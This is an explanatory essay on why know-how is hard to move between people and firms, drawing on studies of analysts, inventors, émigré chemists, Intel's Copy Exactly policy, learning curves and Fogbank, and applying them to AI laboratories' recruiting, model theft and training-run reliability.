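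The German engineer Adolf Busemann had openly presented the idea of swept wings at a conference in Rome in 1935. Several members of the American mission heard him there but saw no promise in the idea, according to *postwar innovation* (2016), an online history of the period. No aircraft then flew fast enough to need such a wing, but by 1945 jet engines had made the problem urgent. In January 1945 Robert Jones, an engineer at the American government's aeronautics agency, independently worked out the advantage of swept wings. He tested them in March and published in May, but nobody acted on his results until the German data confirmed them. The captured documents therefore gave Boeing confidence in an idea that was already available in the United States, much as the German example had encouraged the smelting company.

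Schairer had more than documents, because he could question Busemann in Germany. His colleagues at Boeing had only his letter and their own experience, and they still had to work out how to build the wing. They had studied jet bombers since 1943, had already found that straight wings wasted some of a jet engine's power, and had a wind tunnel to test the alternative. Schairer asked for the letter to go to other companies too, but only Boeing and North American Aviation used it immediately, according to Weapons and Warfare.

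## When a researcher leaves, what goes along and what stays with the team?

Boeing learned about swept wings from one man's letter, while the United States brought over von Braun's rocket engineers as a group. An AI laboratory recruiting from a competitor can likewise hire one person or several. Which works better depends on how much of a researcher's success comes from the people around her. Economists have tried to estimate this for financial analysts, inventors and scientists who changed employers, lost a colleague or fled their country.

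### Star analysts who changed banks

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst studies the companies in one industry and advises investors on them. The paper counts an analyst as a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked her among the top four in the industry she covers in any of those years. The magazine asks professional investors to score analysts on six criteria, including earnings forecasts, stock picks and service, and gives bigger firms' votes more weight. In 1996 fewer than 5 percent of analysts made the ranking.

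Analysts should be able to change banks easily. Most lived in the New York area, so they rarely had to relocate, and they kept covering the same industry for the same clients. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on her bank.

Yet 46 percent of the analysts did poorly in the year after a move. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later. The size of the fall depended heavily on where the analyst went. The researchers compared the six biggest banks, which gave analysts more resources, with the other 72.

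| Type of move | Share of movers | What happened to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Between similar banks | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched analysts who had stayed put |
| From a big bank to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell the most |
| From a smaller bank to a big one | 18% | Often did not fall, but did not improve either |

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda report in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) that analysts who moved alone were among those whose performance declined most. Those who brought colleagues, including other analysts, salespeople and traders, had no significant decline in the short or long term.

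The movers left behind support staff and data as well as knowledge. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information from a company, which his old assistant could have done in under an hour. He also missed a set of industry data that his new bank did not have. An AI researcher who leaves a big laboratory might similarly lose access to chips, test results and internal software, and do worse work without having forgotten anything.

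Moving a whole group did not always help, since its members kept their colleagues but still lost the rest of the firm. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people to County NatWest, the American securities arm of a British bank. Most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there. Another British bank hired 40 of Drexel's star analysts and salespeople, then pushed out the head of its own equities division within a year because of the losses.

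### Did the move cause the decline?

The analysts' moves between banks were not random, so those who moved may have been heading for a decline anyway. Groysberg and colleagues mention that shareholders seem to assume most stars leave near their peak.

Luck alone could produce such a pattern. Suppose an analyst's normal score is 80, and luck adds or subtracts 10 points in any one year. If a bank hires her after a year in which she scored 90, her score will fall back to 80 on average, a drop of 11 percent, even if the new bank suits her as well as the old one. Comparing her with analysts who stayed removes this effect only if they had been equally lucky. A long decline doesn't rule out luck either, because her scores would still average 80 in later years.

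The recovery after two years is harder to explain by luck. Analysts who moved between similar banks eventually caught up with those who had stayed, which is what we would expect if they had needed time to learn how the new bank worked. The difference between analysts who moved up and those who moved down also fits the idea that performance depends partly on the bank. But the biggest banks may have picked analysts who were still improving, and the smaller ones may have had to settle for analysts past their best.

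The same doubt applies to the team moves. A bank will probably pay for an analyst's whole team only if it thinks very highly of her, and colleagues are more likely to follow someone who seems likely to succeed. The steady performance of analysts who moved with their teams could therefore reflect which analysts were able to bring a team, as well as how much the team helped them.

Women made up 18 percent of the sample and had no significant decline in performance after moving, according to Anand (2012), a review of Groysberg's later book on the analysts. If women had less access to the male networks inside their banks, they may have relied more on contacts and methods they could take with them. How much a person takes along would then depend on how they learned to work, even within one profession.

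### When a collaborator dies

Studying deaths avoids much of this problem, because their timing is usually unrelated to how collaborators' careers are going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 57 and with an average of 139 published papers. They paired these scientists with their co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools, which gave 5,267 pairs, and compared each co-author with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator had not died.

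After the star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. Output fell more for co-authors who worked on topics closely related to the star's. It also seemed to fall more for close and recent collaborators, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The decline did not depend on how well connected the star was to the agency that funded most of the work. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

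This result favours the individual, but the sample covered only faculty members, most of whom had their own research. It excluded students and junior researchers unless they later joined a faculty. Those groups were the most likely to have learned a star's methods by working beside him, and a laboratory's unwritten techniques may have mattered far more to them.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, looked at more ordinary collaborations. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and whom they could match with a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications. They then compared the co-inventors of the dead with the co-inventors of the living. For any outcome, such as earnings, the estimated effect is

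(change for co-inventors of the dead) − (change for co-inventors of the living).

Subtracting the second change removes anything that would have happened to both groups, such as a recession or the usual slowing of a career.

Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower. The researchers also examined colleagues at the firm who had never invented with the person who died, and ruled out general disruption of the firm as the main explanation. Most of the loss came from patents the pair would have produced together. The survivors' output of other patents fell much less, so grief is also unlikely to explain the whole effect.

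The loss was larger for pairs who had worked together a lot. Jaravel and colleagues found that the evidence fitted better with partners gradually learning to work together than with some pairs being a good match from the start. Each partner had skills that were useful mainly with the other, and a survivor could not quickly rebuild them with someone new. This suggests that such skills belong to the team, though the team here is a few close partners and not the whole firm.

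The effect also took years to appear in full. An inventor who loses a partner may become less productive at once, but patents from their earlier work keep arriving. The drop was less gradual in technologies where inventors patent quickly. Similarly, a laboratory that loses an important researcher could keep releasing models she helped design, and notice the loss only when it needs new ideas.

Losing a star is not always bad for a field. In a later study of 452 eminent scientists who died early, Azoulay and other co-authors found that researchers who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more articles in the star's specialty afterwards, as Inside Higher Ed reports. Those articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Although collaborators lost a source of ideas, the deaths seem to have made room for ideas from outsiders.

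### Chemists who fled Germany

A researcher's death shows what the people left behind lose, but forced migration comes closer to showing what a rival gains when a researcher arrives. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and later extended the policy to Austria. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traced 26 dismissed chemists who later worked in the United States.

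The researchers compared 166 classes of chemical technology in which German or Austrian professors had American patents. The émigrés had patents in 60 of the classes, and only other professors had patents in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to take off anyway. The researchers therefore predicted the émigrés' fields from the patents that all dismissed chemists had obtained before 1933, when nobody could have known which topics would later grow in America. This raised the estimate to 71 percent. The first estimate may have been too low because anti-Semitism kept some émigrés out of the most promising work. Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. Allowing for earlier trends in each class reduced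 the estimate more than any other check.

Americans could read German patents in both groups of classes being compared, but only one group received the chemists themselves. If the patents had contained everything an American inventor needed, their arrival should have made little difference. But besides passing on unwritten technique, the émigrés taught, supplied new ideas and perhaps made their subjects fashionable, and the patent figures can't separate these effects.

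The increase came from people new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes, and not from established American inventors becoming more productive. The chemists' co-inventors became especially active after 1940, which Moser and colleagues attribute to the time it took for knowledge to pass from professor to collaborator. The study therefore supports the view that individuals carry the knowledge, since a chemist could be useful without his old department, although he needed new partners, who took years to learn from him.

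### One recruit or a group?

How many researchers an AI laboratory needs to recruit depends on what it wants to learn. A researcher who knows that a small change to the attention calculation saves a tenth of the computing power can explain it to new colleagues in an afternoon. Contracts and secrecy law may limit what she is allowed to tell them, but she will still remember it. One recruit should be enough to bring such an idea, and a second who knows the same thing would add little.

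A large training effort needs people who can prepare the data, keep the cluster running, interpret the loss and judge whether the model is good. They also have to know when someone else should handle a problem. If these people resemble Jaravel's inventors, a group that has worked together should do better than equally talented strangers, at least at first. Even a group that moved together would have to learn the new laboratory's machines and code, and might struggle without the old ones, as Drexel's analysts did without their firm.

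The analysts' 20 percent decline is weak evidence of how much a rival gains from a recruit. A researcher who works less well than before may still know something that nobody at her new laboratory knew. If she brings a better training method, her colleagues can also go on using it after she leaves. By contrast, the star analysts' reports stopped when they left the bank that had hired them, as about 36 percent did within three years.

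New colleagues still have to take up what a recruit knows, though. According to IESE Business School, Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato found that hiring a star analyst did not on balance improve the performance of the analysts already at the bank. The newcomer could draw resources away from lower-status colleagues. In an AI laboratory the scarce resource would be computing power, and a recruit whose experiments take chips from other teams could slow them down even if her ideas are good.

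### Meta's superintelligence group

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, after its latest model, Llama 4, was poorly received and senior staff left (Reuters, 2025). Three of the first recruits, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, came from OpenAI, where they had helped set up the Zurich office together in late 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025) names them along with Trapit Bansal, who had reportedly played a key role in starting OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning.

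On 27 June, Meta signed four more OpenAI researchers, according to Gurman and Wagner (2025). Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, listed 11 recruits in a memo. Siegler's *Zuck's Eleven* counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google and one each from Anthropic and Sesame. Palazzolo and Huang, in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*, put the whole intake at 14 researchers and two executives. In July, Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, one of the four signed on 27 June, chief scientist of the superintelligence group. Zhao had been on the team behind the original ChatGPT (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

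Meta hired three people who had built an office together in Zurich, and drew most of the others from one competitor, as one would expect if it thought it needed a group. But a company that wanted separate ideas from a dozen people would also hire a dozen, so the number of hires doesn't show which Meta wanted. A better test would compare the Zurich trio with researchers who came alone from their old laboratories.

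Bansal's move looks more like the transfer of one specialty. Meta had trained Llama 3, so it already had people who could run very large training jobs, and a specialist in reinforcement learning could add something without bringing his own team. By June 2025, however, Yu's team had published its improved version of DeepSeek's method, so Meta could have learned part of the subject by reading. Zhao's promotion within weeks of his arrival suggests that Meta also wanted judgement about which research to pursue, which is harder to get from a paper.

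Even a strong model from the new group would not show that the recruits had supplied what Meta lacked. *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the unit also took over Meta's existing model and research teams. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, in a deal that also brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the unit with Nat Friedman (Fortune, 2025). Better data, more chips or better management could each have produced the same improvement. The number of months Meta took to build a competitive model would reflect the combined effect of these factors and the recruits' contribution.

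A new company offers somewhat clearer evidence, because it has no existing model team that could explain its results. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example, and it now competes with OpenAI at the frontier. They left as a group, which fits the prediction about large training efforts. But founders choose one another, much as analysts choose which colleagues to bring, and they still have to raise money for chips. Anthropic's success shows that a group can rebuild this kind of work elsewhere, but not whether one or two of its founders could have done so with the same money.

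Group moves also change what the old laboratory keeps. If one of three close collaborators leaves, the other two probably still know most of what she knew, although they may work less well without her. If all three leave, the laboratory keeps their code and documents but may have nobody who can explain them.

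## Why is know-how hard to move even inside one cooperative firm?

When a company copies a practice from one office to another, the second office has the documents and can question the people who wrote them. Both offices have the same owner, and contracts and secrecy laws rarely get in the way. If the second office still takes a long time to match the first, something other than secrecy must be slowing it down. A thief has fewer documents and nobody to ask, so he should expect at least as much trouble unless his engineers are better than those in the second office.

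Companies often fail to use what they already know. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) mentions performance gaps of up to ten to one between comparable units of the same company, and says gaps of two to one were fairly common. Szulanski tested the explanations managers usually gave, which were jealousy between departments, poor incentives and a dislike of anything "not invented here".

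### 122 transfers in eight companies

Szulanski surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, Rank Xerox and Kaiser Permanente, about 122 transfers of 38 practices. The practices ranged from software development procedures to a method of calculating costs, and each needed many people to work together. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that already had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party. He got 271 back, a response rate of 61 percent.

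He called a difficult transfer "sticky". Some of his questions were about the result, such as whether the transfer ran late, went over budget or disappointed the recipient. Others were about problems at four stages: deciding on the transfer, putting the practice in place, getting it to work well and making it routine. One was whether the recipient had known what questions to ask.

Szulanski then compared these answers with nine possible barriers, using a statistical method that gives a larger weight to barriers that contributed more to the overall pattern of difficulty.

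| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient had low absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| People were unsure why the practice worked | 0.34 |
| Source and recipient had a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacked motivation | 0.18 |
| Organisation did little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| Recipient did not see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| Practice had no proven record | 0.09 |
| Source lacked motivation | 0.05 |
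| Recipient was poor at making new practices stick | −0.25 |

Absorptive capacity is a recipient's ability to understand and use outside knowledge, and it depends mostly on what the recipient already knows. The negative weight in the last row means that units that were good at keeping a practice going had more trouble adopting a new one. Szulanski surveyed them only four to eight months after they started using the new practice, so he suspects that they were still attached to their old routines.

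Motivation mattered less than managers supposed, but the choice of companies may partly explain this. Szulanski picked firms that had strong incentives to share practices and already prioritized doing so, so he probably saw few unmotivated units. Missing answers left only 87 questionnaires for the main analysis. When he repeated it with 142, only the three largest weights kept their rank. He warns that correlations can't establish causes, and that he heard little about transfers that companies had abandoned.

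His measure of uncertainty also combines understanding with documentation. He asked whether people could explain a failure afterward, and whether useful manuals existed and described what people did. A high score could therefore mean that nobody understood the practice, or just that nobody had written it down properly.

A thief's engineers presumably want to succeed, so their absorptive capacity (their ability to understand and use outside knowledge) matters most in a theft. An experienced AI laboratory should get far more out of the same stolen files than a newcomer would.

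### The price of what blueprints leave out

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured what companies spent on passing on and absorbing the know-how needed to get a manufacturing technology working in another country. This know-how included methods of organisation, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but not the knowledge contained in equipment, blueprints or technical specifications. Across 26 projects, these costs averaged 19 percent of the total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 percent, according to von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*.

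Both sides cooperated fully in these projects, so a thief would probably pay more. But even a cost several times the average would not stop a determined government, and a rival also loses time. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of 20 projects that used American technology to build factories abroad, found that companies could finish sooner if they spent more. It measured this tradeoff as an elasticity, where a value of 2 means that finishing 10 percent sooner costs about 20 percent more. The elasticity was higher when nobody had used the technology commercially before, so a rival in a hurry to copy an untried method should expect speed to be particularly expensive.

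### Taking the problem to the knowledge

Von Hippel defined the stickiness of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The same file can therefore be sticky for one reader and not for another. People can work on a problem anywhere if the information they need is cheap to move, but von Hippel argued that they tend to work where the information is if it is sticky.

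He and a colleague, Marcie Tyre, studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assembled circuit boards. The machines' designers worked in a laboratory two to three hours' drive from the factory. They watched the machine fail, took test results back to the laboratory, and often returned to the factory for more. The work moved between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. No single fact the designers needed was hard to send, but they couldn't tell which ones they needed until they had investigated at the factory. A complete written account would therefore have had to describe almost everything there.

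A thief can run experiments on his own machines, but he can't check how the original system behaves unless he still has access to the laboratory's network or to someone who works there.

If going back and forth costs too much, a company may pay to make the knowledge easier to move. Customers who wanted a custom chip used to describe it to a manufacturer, wait for an expensive prototype, find the faults and start again. Manufacturers later built the limits of their production process into software that let customers design and test chips themselves. Every customer needed the same knowledge of the factory, so the manufacturer could spread the cost of the software over all of them. An AI laboratory has the same reason to build its most frequently needed know-how into tools first. A thief who copied the tools would get the routine procedures but miss the advice that people rarely need.

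### Copying a factory down to the paint

In the 1980s, when the chip company Intel moved a new process into an ordinary factory, the yield, or share of chips that worked, predictably fell and then slowly recovered. This became known as the "Intel U", after the shape of the curve (Intel, 1998). Engineers at the receiving factories often installed newer machines or improved the recipe during the move. In one case, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and the two factories' yields took about a year to become equal.

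Intel's solution was a method called Copy Exactly! Engineers had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel leader recalls that when his 21 staff asked to vote on the idea, he agreed but gave himself 22 votes. The factories had the same equipment, paint, tiles and air conditioning. China Daily (2006) reports that engineers even tried to match the colour of workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent lights.

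Intel copied such details because it couldn't be sure which ones mattered. In one case, the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. Von Hippel quotes a physicist who imagined a similar problem with gravitational-wave detectors. A copy might fail because the original technician always weighed down the glued parts with an issue of the journal *Physical Review*, and nobody thought to mention it.

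Engineers compared the new factory with the development factory at four levels. They first compared inputs such as gas flow and temperature, then the result of each step, then small test structures, and last the finished chips. If a measurement differed, they had to find the cause. Intel warned them not to compensate by adjusting another setting, because this could upset something that nobody was measuring.

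Exact copying also makes faults easier to trace. Suppose two factories differ in n ways and a fault appears only with a certain combination of differences. Engineers may then have to test up to

2^n

combinations, which is 4 for two differences and 1,024 for ten. In one of Intel's transfers, something was damaging the fine metal lines on the chips. The engineers had only two suspects, and found within a week that somebody had mistyped a recipe.

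Intel wrote in 1998 that the U had disappeared. It was praising its own method and had also improved its manufacturing in other ways, so copying may not deserve all the credit. But Intel kept copying, and its *Manufacturing Capital*, from around the end of 2020, still describes transferring new processes "identically" from a central development factory.

Intel sent employees from around the world to its development laboratory in Oregon for more than a year, each to learn a small part of the recipe and take it home. Some of that time was probably ordinary training that any factory worker would need, but Intel thought the visits were worthwhile even though it already had all the documents and identical machines.

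The policy's main drawback was that engineers had less freedom to improve things locally. The Intel leader admits that it "drives a lot of our people nuts", because an engineer with a better idea had to get it introduced at every site at once. Shang-Yi Chiang, formerly of Intel's competitor TSMC, described another drawback in an oral history quoted on SemiWiki. He said that when more efficient equipment came out a year later, TSMC adopted it and Intel did not, so TSMC's costs fell below Intel's. He thought Intel could afford this because its processors sold for so much. Chiang exaggerates when he says that Intel never changed a process once it reached manufacturing, since the rules allowed changes that all the factories made together.

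Research on other companies gives some support to Intel's caution. Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, analysed 122 internal transfers and found that adapting a practice to local conditions made it harder to move across a border, the opposite of what they had expected. However, units may adapt a practice because they are already having trouble with it, which could explain part of the link.

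### What a thief could copy exactly

Intel's experience suggests that a company can reproduce a process it doesn't fully understand, as long as it copies everything. Making a complete copy is much easier with software than with a factory, provided a thief also has the laboratory's data, software versions and type of chip.

Partial documents are much less useful to a thief. He has to replace each missing part with something of his own, and if the model turns out badly, any of those replacements could be the cause. If he has to replace ten parts, he is like the factory with ten differences, but he has no development factory to compare with.

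Training logs could fill some of that gap. If they record the loss every thousand steps, the thief can see roughly when his run starts to differ from the original, much as Intel's engineers compared results at each manufacturing step. A laboratory therefore has good reason to guard old logs and checkpoints, like those used to find the fault in SmolLM3, as closely as its code.

Exact copying is no use to a thief who wants to make something different. Intel told its engineers not to use it when developing new processes, because development depends on trying things out.

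### Moving know-how within an AI company

The studies by Szulanski and Teece have no well-known counterpart for AI laboratories. Google's 2023 merger of its Brain team with DeepMind would have been a good subject for one. Researchers could have recorded how many weeks each team needed to run the other's training code and reach the same loss, and how many questions it had to ask. We can't judge how well know-how moved between the teams from the quality of Google's later models, because the company's chips, data and research were changing at the same time.

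Research on other software companies gives some idea of what to expect. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that most know-how stays unshared for reasons other than secrecy. Employees don't know who could use what they know, nobody prompts them to share it, and they are too busy to explain it. Teams that work apart also invent different names for the same thing, so someone who searches the company's documents for one name misses pages that use another. A thief searching stolen files would have the same difficulty and could not ask a colleague for the other name.

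Sundaresan proposes that employees' AI assistants should question each other. An engineer stuck on a problem could then get the reasoning that a colleague recorded while solving it three months earlier, without a meeting. Sundaresan built a prototype but has not measured whether it helps a company, and accepts that it can capture only traces of relational tacit knowledge. The design keeps each person's records in a separate store, so a thief would have to break into many stores to collect them all.

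## How much know-how comes from practice, and how quickly is it lost?

Before Intel began copying its factories exactly, each new one started with a low yield that rose as its staff made more chips. Economists have measured this kind of improvement for decades, mostly in aircraft manufacturing and shipbuilding. A few have also tried to measure how fast a company loses these gains when production slows.

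### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that aircraft needed less labour and material as a factory built more of them. Economists usually write the relationship as

unit cost = a × (experience)^(−b),

where experience is the number of units the factory has made, including the current one, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast costs fall. Each doubling of experience multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Wright's estimates led engineers to expect a 20 percent fall with each doubling, as Benkard explains in *Learning and Forgetting*. This means that 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

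If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The hundredth takes about 22,700 hours and the two-hundredth about 18,200. The labour needed per aircraft therefore falls by 20,000 hours between the first and the second, but by only about 4,500 between the hundredth and the two-hundredth.

The formula doesn't show whether the workers or the process improved. Benkard notes that in aircraft factories and shipyards, workers mainly get faster by repeating their tasks, while in chemical plants and chip factories, engineers keep making small changes to the process. A shipyard loses a riveter's speed when she leaves, but a chip factory keeps a better temperature setting after the engineer who found it has gone. AI training is probably closer to chipmaking, because many of its improvements end up in code.

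### What a year's pause does

To allow for forgetting, economists replace the simple count of units with a stock of experience that shrinks over time:

experience this month = retained share × last month's experience + new output.

Suppose a factory builds four aircraft a month and retains 96 percent of its experience each month. Its experience levels off at 100 aircraft, where the monthly loss of four equals the monthly gain. If the factory then closes for a year, its experience falls to 100 × 0.96^12, or about 61. On the 20 percent curve, the next aircraft takes about 17 percent more labour than the last one before the closure.

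Recovery takes longer than the pause. After a year of building four aircraft a month again, the factory has rebuilt its experience to only 76, and it still needs 9 percent more labour than before it closed.

A company can forget in this sense even if none of its workers do. If it lays people off when orders fall, they may have other jobs by the time orders return, so it has to train new workers.

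### Liberty ships and a Lockheed airliner

During the Second World War, American shipyards built many Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) compared the yards' monthly output with their labour and accumulated experience. They estimated that a yard retained only about 75 percent of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, about 3 percent would be left after a year.

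Peter Thompson later returned to the original records in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting. His paper *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". His earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had already raised doubts about how much the yards had learned. It showed that the estimates changed when he accounted for investment in buildings and equipment, and that the yards had achieved some of their gains by lowering quality.

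Benkard studied the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built from 1970 to 1984. He had the labour hours for each of the 250 aircraft, and demand was so unsteady that yearly output ranged from 4 to 42. The hours fell as expected until the 112th aircraft, which took about a sixth as much labour as the first. They then rose to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, in March 1980.

A simple learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well but can't explain the later rise in hours per aircraft. The strike by Lockheed's machinists in late 1977 doesn't seem to explain it either, because it came more than two years before the peak. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on during the slump, hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. When Benkard added forgetting to the learning curve, its total squared error fell by more than three-quarters.

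Costs could affect output as well as the other way round, because an unexpectedly costly aircraft might lead Lockheed to raise its price and build fewer. To separate the two effects, Benkard used influences on output that Lockheed did not control, such as oil prices and world income.

Lockheed introduced a model with a shorter fuselage in 1978. Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of the work was common to the two versions, so each aircraft of one type counted as only 0.7 of an aircraft toward the company's experience with the other. After allowing for this, he found that Lockheed retained about 96 percent of its experience each month.

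The table applies each estimate of forgetting to a year's pause, using the same 20 percent learning curve.

| Study | Retained each month | Left after a year | Labour for the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 75% | 3% | About three times as much |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 96% | 61% | 17% more |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, if forgetting is zero | 100% | 100% | No change |

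Benkard's own estimates showed faster learning, with the labour needed falling by 35 to 40 percent each time experience doubled. At those rates, a year's pause would raise the labour needed by 36 to 43 percent.

### Why the estimates differ

The two studies of Liberty ships cover the same yards, so their different results must come from their data and methods. Thompson could allow for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that moved on to more complicated ships would need more hours per ship, and an economist who didn't know about the change could mistake the increase for forgetting.

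Estimates of forgetting also depend on the assumed shape of the learning curve. In the factory that built four aircraft a month, costs stopped falling because experience stopped growing at 100. Costs would also level off in a factory that lost no know-how but had run out of things to improve. Benkard points out that when production is steady, 20 percent learning without forgetting can look the same as 25 percent learning with 5 percent forgetting. The sharp swings in Lockheed's output made it much easier to tell the two apart.

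Lockheed may also have lost know-how unusually fast. Its contract with the machinists' union let senior workers take over the jobs of junior ones during layoffs and gave existing staff priority for vacancies. Filling one opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Because Lockheed built so few aircraft, workers repeated some tasks only rarely.

The L-1011 is the better evidence that companies lose know-how, but it is one product from one company. None of these estimates applies directly to an AI laboratory, where the work and the pattern of turnover are different.

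### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and later closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began planning to make more so it could refurbish one type of warhead.

By then the agency no longer knew how to make it, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. It had also dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. The agency allowed two years to relearn the process in a new building, but the building opened about a year late. The agency also stopped work at the pilot plant for a time to pay for other programmes. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches.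 An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal that explained what had gone wrong. The staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their product was purer than the original and lacked an impurity the material needed. The old process had left that impurity in, and the original makers had not recognised its role. The staff had to change the new process to put the impurity back.

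This loss differs from that of an expert who retires without sharing what she knows, because the original makers did not know the impurity mattered and so could not have warned their successors. The new team removed it by modernising the process. An exact copy of the old plant and its supplies might have preserved it, just as Intel's copying preserved details that nobody understood.

NNSA disputed the auditors' account. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It said that any new plant for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but accepted that the retirements had made the work harder. The agency had an obvious interest in this version, but the two accounts are closer than they sound, because a team can have a recipe and still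 be unable to make the product.

The missing knowledge also cost less than the usual summary suggests. Of the $69 million total reported by GAO, only $22 million went on solving the production problems, while $23 million went on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay. The auditors noted that the building opened a year late, almost exactly matching the delay to the warhead, so better management might have given the staff enough time to find the problem without missing the deadline.

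*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) describes how weapon designers had feared a similar loss since nuclear testing ended in 1992. NNSA's own review after an earlier refurbishment had also warned about manufacturing, cautioning against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

### What counts as experience in AI training?

Lockheed could measure its experience in aircraft built, but an AI laboratory has no obvious unit. Suppose a laboratory has completed four full training runs and 1,000 small experiments. Doubling its experience could take years if only full runs count, since it would need four more, but perhaps only a few months if small experiments count equally.

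The right way to count practice depends on the skill. Small experiments are good practice for choosing hyperparameters, but they don't reveal faults that appear only over time or at full scale, such as the one in SmolLM3's data loader.

Measuring practice by computing power would give more weight to large runs, but a large run that goes smoothly may teach engineers little about handling failures. The Marin team probably learned more about unstable training from its one troublesome model than it would have from several stable ones.

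Benkard's treatment of Lockheed's two models suggests that it would be better to estimate how much each kind of work contributes to each skill. A small experiment might add almost a full unit of experience in choosing a learning rate, but very little in keeping 16,000 GPUs running. A laboratory that paused its large runs but continued its small ones would then keep some skills in practice while others faded.

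### Did large training runs become more reliable?

Hardware failures are one of the few things for which developers have published counts. The table shows the computing time per reported failure for three runs, to allow for their different sizes, in GPU-days (one GPU running for a day).

| Model | GPUs | Reported failures | GPU-days per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) | 992 | About 105 restarts in two months | About 570 |
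| BLOOM (2022) | 384 | One or two GPUs lost a week | 1,300 to 2,700 |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | 16,000 | 419 in 54 days | About 2,100 |

Failures appear nearly four times rarer in Meta's Llama 3 run than in its OPT-175B run. But OPT-175B may just have had a bad cluster, since BLOOM's failure rate in 2022 was about the same as Llama 3's two years later. The developers also counted different things, such as lost GPUs or restarts, and Meta's engineers only estimated how often software had restarted OPT-175B.

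The drop in manual recovery work is clearer. Engineers restarted OPT-175B by hand about once every 1,700 GPU-days. During the Llama 3 run, software handled almost all recoveries, and people dealt with about one failure per 200,000 GPU-days. Meta reported that Llama 3 was training more than 90 percent of the time, compared with little more than half for OPT-175B.

Much of this improvement seems to have come from turning the engineers' routine into software. Larger clusters need such software more because they fail more often. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs fails about every three hours, and one of 100,000 would fail about every half hour.

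Later reports are harder to compare because they emphasise how stable the training loss was. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that the training loss of its Kimi K2 model never spiked. That same year, the Marin and SmolLM3 teams were still having serious trouble with much smaller models. We would expect this if experience stayed largely within teams, but the designs, chips and budgets also differed.

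### Why nobody can draw the curve for AI

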